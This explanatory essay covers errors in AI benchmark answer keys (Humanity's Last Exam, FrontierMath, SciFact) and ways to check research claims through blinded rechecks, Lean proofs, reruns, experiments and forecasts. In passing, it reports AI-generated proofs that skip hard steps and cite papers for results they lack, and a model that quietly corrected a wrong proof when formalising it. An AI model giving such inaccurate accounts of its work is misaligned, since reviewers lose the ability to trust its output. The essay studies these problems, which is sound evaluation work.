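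### When the model and the key share mistakes

A model's errors often match the errors in the answer key, because both can come from the same source. Suppose a benchmark has 100 claims, and annotators mislabelled 15 claims about eelgrass because they relied on a review article that was wrong. The other 85 labels are correct. If a model that learned from the same article reproduces all 15 errors and gets 5 of the other 85 claims wrong, it scores 95%, although its true accuracy is 80%. A perfect model would score 85%, ten points lower, even though it is 20 points more accurate.

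Developers who try several versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score can unintentionally favour versions that share the answer key's mistakes. Training on a published key would have a stronger effect.

With two labels, a score can differ from the true accuracy by at most e in either direction. Two models are therefore certain to be ranked correctly only if their scores differ by more than 2e, or 30 points in this example. That is the worst case, and real models' errors probably overlap much less with the key's. But a lead of two or three points means little if nobody knows how many of the leader's mistakes are also in the key.

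### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. A question went forward only if several leading models failed it. As with SimpleQA Verified, this filter tends to increase the share of questions whose recorded answers are wrong.

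The creators logged over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those stumped the models, they would make up 16% of the 13,000. Human reviewers then had to catch these errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

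In 2025 FutureHouse, the nonprofit behind PaperQA2, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that FutureHouse used PaperQA2 and independent experts to compare 321 answers with the literature. Peer-reviewed work directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

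An answer that contradicts published work isn't always wrong. HLE accepted questions based on unpublished research, so a contributor may occasionally have known something that wasn't in the literature. The result also depends on what PaperQA2 found. In response, Scale AI revised the HLE paper and reported an error rate of 18% from its own check. The two checks may have counted different things as errors, so it is hard to say which figure is more accurate. Even 18% is high enough to distort comparisons between leading models.

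Several groups have tried to repair the benchmark. Scale AI offered a bounty for reports of major errors soon after the launch, and The Decoder reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. If a question seemed repairable, two expert teams separately proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them.

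They kept 668 questions as they were, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up 73% of the total, but not all of them had wrong answers, because many revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. "Changed questions" are those with new question text or a new answer.

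| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
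| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The gains imply that the changed questions make up about a quarter of the set. The corrections raised every model's score without changing the overall order, so the original key measured accuracy poorly but ranked the models fairly well. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max have identical scores in both "before" columns, which may be a copying error. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than most of its rivals.

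All the models did better on the changed questions than on the rest. For Grok 4.1, the totals imply an accuracy of about 24% on the unchanged questions, compared with 43% on the changed ones. This is possibly because many of the changed questions were never very hard and got into HLE only because their listed answers were wrong. But the experts who corrected the key could also see models' answers, which may have biased their corrections towards those answers. The unchanged questions also include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong answers in the key.

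A correction can also be debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. One question asked what share of the proposals would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but a contributor who had real hardware in mind might reasonably object.

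### FrontierMath

Mathematics benchmarks can also contain many errors. Experts can check a proof without searching the literature, but checking can take a long time. A typical problem in FrontierMath, a set of original problems from the research institute Epoch AI, takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid.

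A human review followed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the new version corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. In Tier 4, the hardest group, the update affected 19 of 50 problems. The 42% can include errors in a problem's wording as well as wrong answers. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, but only a later review with AI help revealed how many were faulty.

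Scores from before and after such an update measure different things. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the new version changed both the problems and how answers are evaluated. A model may therefore score higher on the new version than an older model did on the old one without being any better.

### Rechecking older factuality datasets

Huang and colleagues found similar problems when they ran their verifier, DeepFact-Eval, on three existing datasets. They rechecked only the claims where the verifier disagreed with the dataset's label.

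On SciFact, the verifier DeepFact-Eval matched 159 of 188 labels (84.6%). For 12 of the 29 disagreements, the abstract supplied with the claim didn't support SciFact's label. For the other 17, experts compared the reasons for each side without knowing which side was SciFact's. They sided with the verifier on four and with SciFact on six, and could not settle seven. In one disagreement, SciFact had labelled false a claim that bone marrow cells contribute to adult macrophages, a type of immune cell. Its evidence came from one setting in which transplanted marrow contributed little, but the claim was general and may hold in other tissues.

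From these results, Huang and colleagues estimate that the verifier's real accuracy on SciFact is 94.7%. The estimate counts the verifier as correct on all 12 poorly supported labels and on 40% of the other 17 disagreements. That seems generous, because a label can be right even if the abstract paired with it doesn't show why. If the verifier were given credit only for the four disagreements in which experts preferred its reasons, its accuracy would be 86.7%.

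On Factcheck-Bench, the verifier matched 164 of 200 labels (82.0%), and the researchers estimate its real accuracy at 93.0%. They rechecked the 36 disagreements themselves and attributed 32 to problems with the labels. Counting all 32 as correct would give 98%, so the 93.0% doesn't follow from their count.

The third dataset, ExpertQA, contains sentences that experts had labelled on a five-point scale. Huang and colleagues used 200 sentences labelled "definitely correct" or "definitely incorrect", and the verifier disagreed with 90 of these labels. The researchers judged 14 of the disputed sentences impossible to check and gave 30 of the other 76 to new experts to relabel. The new experts saw neither the original labels nor the verifier's, and they agreed with the verifier on 28, even though the original experts had said they were sure. But the new experts could use language models for the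 task, so they may have shared some of the verifier's mistakes.

### Why checking only disagreements flatters the model

Rechecking only disagreements saves a lot of work and finds real errors. But it misses any mistake that the model and the key share, and otto-SR's adjudicators may have missed some for this reason. It can also raise the model's score but never lower it, because the model gains a point when reviewers side with it and loses nothing when they side with the key.

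In the earlier example with 15 wrong labels, the copying model disagrees with the key on five claims. Reviewers who checked those five would find that the key was right on all of them and leave the model's score at 95%, fifteen points too high. If they checked the perfect model's disagreements instead, they would find all 15 wrong labels, and the corrected key would give the perfect model 100% and the copying model 80%. The errors reviewers find depend on which model's disagreements they check, so they should find more by pooling disagreements from several very different models.

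The size of the bias depends on how many of the unchecked labels are wrong. If a is the share of claims on which the model matches the key, r the share of those labels that are right, and w the share of disagreements in which the model is right, then

true accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

Checking only disagreements means assuming that r is 100%. For SciFact, a is 84.6%, and Huang and colleagues' estimate implies that w is about 66%. If 5% of the matching labels were wrong, the verifier's accuracy would be about 90%, and if 10% were wrong, it would be about 86%. A modest number of mistakes shared by the verifier and SciFact could therefore erase most of the improvement from 84.6% to 94.7%.

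### A sample that includes agreements

The remedy is to recheck some of the agreements as well. Researchers can mix the disagreements with a random sample of agreements, remove both the key's labels and the model's, and have specialists label every claim from scratch. This gives an estimate of r as well as w, so the model's score can fall. The claims are mixed because reviewers who know a claim is disputed may look harder for a mistake in the key.

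The sample of agreements has to be fairly large. If specialists check 60 and find no errors, up to about 5% of all the agreements could still be wrong. If they find three errors, the true error rate could be from about 1% to 14%. For SciFact, that range would put the verifier's accuracy between about 83% and 94%, even if we treat w as exact.

The third trainer who answered 1,000 finished SimpleQA questions provided a check of this kind, because the sample was not limited to questions that models got wrong. Zhai and colleagues reviewed every HLE question and did not treat agreement between models and the key as proof that an answer was right. But questions that strong models consistently failed could get an extra review, so the team may still have found a larger share of the key's wrong answers that models disagreed with than of those that models also gave.

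The usefulness of a blinded sample depends on how accurate its reviewers are. Working alone, the DeepFact specialists judged 61% of the known-answer items correctly, and reviewers with that accuracy could add as many errors as they removed. Reviewers need more time and better sources than the original annotators had. If the reviewers, the answer key and the model all rely on the same mistaken article, this method won't find the error either.

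### Is a judge good if it agrees with people?

Researchers usually validate an automatic judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones. In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) present a judge that scores answers without an answer key. It writes search queries, summarises the results, searches again if necessary and then gives a verdict. They report "substantial to perfect agreement" between its verdicts and human evaluations on several sets of open-ended questions.

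How much such agreement shows depends on how often the people are right. Suppose they are right about 80% of answers and each verdict is either "correct" or "incorrect":

| Judge | True accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Makes independent mistakes | 80% | 68% |
| Makes few, independent mistakes | 95% | 77% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 80% |
| Repeats every human verdict | 80% | 100% |

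A researcher who chose the judge with the highest agreement would pick the last one, which is no better than the people it copies.

When a judge and a person agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so their accuracy can differ by at most the share of answers they disagree on. If they agree on 95% of answers and the person is right on 80%, the judge is right on between 75% and 85%. High agreement therefore shows that a judge is accurate on simple factual questions, where people with a search engine are nearly always right. On claims from deep research reports, it might only show that the judge misses what specialists miss.

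The same problem affects studies of whether models can replace expert annotators. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine. The four models without extended reasoning averaged between 64% and 69%, and the researchers concluded that models were notably behind human experts. But they treated the experts' labels as the truth, so the experts would score 100% by definition. They did not recruit new experts for the same task because they thought it would be unfair to compare them with the original, highly selected annotators.

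The conclusion may still be right for those models, which are now old. The experts had written guidelines and reached a consensus. When a task is mainly sorting text into categories that a guideline defines, their consensus may come close to defining the right answer. But no guideline can settle a factual question such as whether dredging killed the eelgrass.

Researchers only need to examine the disagreements between a judge and its human annotators to find out which is more accurate, because the agreements affect both equally. Suppose a judge and an annotator disagree on 30 of 200 claims, and reviewers with better evidence side with the judge on 20 and the annotator on 10. If the reviewers are right, the judge is five percentage points more accurate ((20 − 10) ÷ 200), even if the two share many mistakes. The verifier from Huang and colleagues looks much more accurate than ExpertQA's labels,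 since experts sided with it on 28 of 30 disputed claims. The SciFact disputes give no reason to prefer the verifier, because experts sided with SciFact's labels on six of the ten they could settle. Researchers would still have to check the agreements to learn how accurate either side is.

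## What can replace a human label when no annotator can check the claim?

Rechecking an answer key only helps if the reviewers can judge the claims better than the first annotators did. When nobody can, researchers need a test that doesn't depend on how convincing a reader finds the claim. A computer can check a formal proof, and someone can rerun an analysis, do a new experiment or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. Each of these tests something narrower than the original claim, so a person still has to decide whether it is a suitable test of that claim.

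### Expert verdicts on unpublished proofs

A mathematical proof should be easier to judge than a claim about eelgrass, because it contains the whole argument for its conclusion. But experts' verdicts on proofs can change quickly. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set a test called *First Proof*, with ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, publicly available models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review.

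OpenAI posted its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that, based on experts' feedback, at least six of them had a high chance of being correct, including the one for problem 2. By 20 February, the organisers had published their commentary and other mathematicians had examined the attempts. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the problem 2 proof but still thought the other five were probably correct. A benchmark that had collected its gold labels a week earlier would have recorded a wrong proof as correct.

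The organisers did not grade the first round. For the second, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), they recruited 30 referees to grade 39 proofs from four AI systems. Two or three specialists read each proof without knowing which system wrote it. Seven of the ten problems received a passing proof from at least one system, though not necessarily the same system each time.

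The referees repeatedly found that the proofs covered routine steps in great detail and skipped the hardest ones. Some proofs cited papers for results that the papers did not contain. A reader who spot-checked such a proof would mostly see sound steps. A referee could also pass a proof with a gap if they were confident that a specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to check the fix. The label on such a proof therefore depends partly on the referee's prediction about a correction nobody has written.

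Scores in the third round, released on 14 October, ranged from nine problems out of ten for a system called ProofCouncil to none for one called Humanize. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the rounds, because the problems and the scoring rules changed.

### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker removes the need to trust a referee on each step. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example that shows both what Lean can do and where it can mislead. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In Lean, one could state it like this:

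```
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1
```

The first line assumes that x is a real number no less than −1, and the second states the conclusion. To prove it, one can rewrite the expression as (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative here either, so their product can't be. Once Lean accepts the proof, a reader doesn't need to follow it, provided the author added no extra assumptions and didn't use "sorry", a keyword that leaves a step unproved.

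A person still has to read the statement. If the author had typed `1 ≤ x` by mistake, Lean would still have accepted a proof, but the theorem would no longer cover x = 0. If the author had accidentally included two contradictory assumptions, Lean would have accepted a proof of any conclusion. These mistakes are easy to spot in two lines, but the statement of a research result may rest on many pages of definitions.

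The written proof also needs its own check. Bastounis and colleagues wrote a wrong proof of the same claim, using the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who used Lean's result to judge the written proof would have wrongly labelled it correct.

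### When the code and the paper differ

The same thing can happen in important work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. It also released a Lean version, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the two don't match. For example, one lemma in the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker.

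They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The main theorem and the printed lemma should therefore get separate labels. A mathematician can rely on the Lean proof when building on the theorem, but Lean has not checked the paper's argument for the lemma.

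A Lean proof also doesn't establish what a result should be called. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics. It initially kept the 1,147-page manuscript private. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* says that outside assessments of the central part mainly checked whether the Lean version matched the written claims. The post also disputes OpenAI's description of another part as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, because the theory has no Higgs field. Even a flawless proof wouldn't answer that objection, because physicists have to decide whether the theorem is about the object they care about.

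### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a machine-checked proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is roughly 156 with a Lean proof and 216 without. OpenAI said that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors and promised quick corrections, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

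OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

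Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's account that an internal audit caught it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) credits outside experts. If outside experts found it, there is less reason to expect OpenAI's own checks to catch the remaining errors.

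Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) have been withdrawn, but that is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many of the others a specialist has read closely. There seems to be no public count of the results that outside mathematicians have confirmed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

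Refereeing the rest would be a large job. First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 proofs of at most 12 pages each. At the same rate, 216 results would need about 166 referees, and more if the manuscripts are longer. Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. A mathematician at Monash University said a colleague could not understand the one about one of his favourite problems.

Selection is another reason for caution about the results without Lean proofs. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If one attempt in a hundred produced a wrong proof that looked right to the company, and all of these were published, there would be 40 false results, or 11% of 372. The true figure could be much lower, but a low error rate per attempt can still produce a noticeable share of false results when someone publishes only the apparent successes.

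A correct proof also doesn't show that a result is new; only a literature search can test that. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. The man who runs the list replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found published solutions he had missed.

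### Rerunning an analysis

Many claims in research reports come from data, and rerunning the code on that data shows whether it produces the reported number. A person must still judge whether the calculation answers the question.

In an invented example, a model compares ten dredged bays with ten undredged ones and reports that eelgrass vanished from 60% of the dredged bays and 30% of the others. Rerunning the code gives the same percentages, but the code counts any bay with no recent survey as having no eelgrass. Four of the six dredged bays counted as losses had no recent survey. Without those four, eelgrass vanished from two of six dredged bays, or 33%, which is close to the 30% for undredged bays.

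An independent analysis of the same data is a stronger test, because a second analyst may not repeat the first analyst's mistake. The scientists who checked the Kosmos system's data analyses did this without seeing its code. If the data are wrong, though, both analysts will get the wrong answer.

Running code can also answer practical questions that a proof leaves open. One of OpenAI's October results concerns multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. It reportedly cuts the number of steps for an n-by-n matrix to roughly n^2.25, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method. The proof concerns what happens as n grows without limit. If the new method carried a fixed overhead of a million, it would only win when

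1,000,000 × n^2.25 < n³, which means n > 100 million

The overhead here is made up, but according to a reaction thezvi quotes, nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice. An asymptotically faster method may not be faster on a computer, and the only way to test that is to run it.

Outsiders can't check some claims by repeating the work. OpenAI posted hundreds of results on major math problems and said that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until the company releases the model and others can repeat the results.

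### Doing a new experiment

An experiment can test a claim that existing data cannot settle. It shows what happened to particular plants, patients or materials under particular conditions. Someone has to decide in advance what result would count against the claim.

Take the claim that cloudy water makes eelgrass more vulnerable to heat. An ecologist might assign plants at random to clear or cloudy tanks and then heat half of each group. Suppose these shares of the plants die:

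| | Not heated | Heated |
|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 5% | 40% |
| Cloudy water | 25% | 60% |

Heating raises eelgrass mortality by 35 percentage points in both cloudy and clear water, so the experiment gives no sign that cloudy water makes heat more deadly. But cloudy water also kills eelgrass by itself. Someone who looked only at the heated tanks would see 60% mortality in cloudy water against 40% in clear water, and would probably label the claim "Supported".

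Planting eelgrass in several real bays would also show whether the result holds outside a tank, but it would take years and cost far more than asking an expert for a label.

A successful experiment also doesn't show that the model had the idea. If its prompt contained an ecologist's unpublished notes, the claim could be true but the idea could be the ecologist's. Infobae reported a similar dispute in mathematics, in which two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, and the company denied it. Settling such a dispute requires records of what the model received, which proof checkers and laboratory experiments don't provide.

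### Waiting for a forecast to resolve

People can't check a forecast when it is made, but they may be able to check it against the outcome later if it is precise enough. They could argue endlessly about whether "Eelgrass will recover in Harle Bay" came true, but they could check "a survey in September 2028 will find at least one hectare of eelgrass in the inner bay" by running the survey.

Forecasts can also provide indirect evidence about explanations. Suppose the harbour board stops dredging and ecologists replant the bay. If dredging was the main cause of the losses, they think the new plants have an 80% chance of surviving. If warming was, they put the chance at 30%. Someone who started out undecided between the two should update as follows:

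- If the plants survive, the probability that dredging was the main cause rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%.
- If they die, it falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7) = 22%.

Either result is useful but not conclusive, because the calculation leaves out other causes, such as disease, and both percentages are experts' judgements that could be wrong.

A long record of forecasts is more informative than a single forecast. If a model gives 100 events an 80% chance each and about 80 of them happen, its probabilities deserve some trust on similar questions, but may deserve much less on other kinds, especially questions that never resolve. Waiting for outcomes is also slow, and by September 2028 the developer will probably have replaced the model that made the forecast.

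### Claims that none of these can settle

Experiments and forecasts mostly cannot verify historical claims. No experiment can show what the harbour board's surveyors recorded in 1931, and a forecast about replanted eelgrass is only weak evidence of what killed the old meadow. If nobody measured the water at the time, the cause may always be uncertain.

Interpretive claims are no easier to verify. Two historians could agree on every document about Harle Bay and still disagree about whether the 1931 survey was a turning point in how the board treated the bay. A good annotator would notice if either historian had been careless with the evidence, but no further measurement would show which reading is right. A debate between two models might expose a weak argument, though someone would still have to judge the stronger ones.

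Clinical generalisations are partly testable, because a trial can measure a drug's average effect on the people who enrol. A claim about all young and middle-aged adults goes beyond those people. Rare harms are also very hard to measure. If a serious heart problem affects one person in 1,000 each year and a drug raises that risk by a fifth, a one-year trial would need about 430,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Doctors therefore rely on smaller trials, patient records and knowledge of how the drug works, and must judge how far each applies to each patient.
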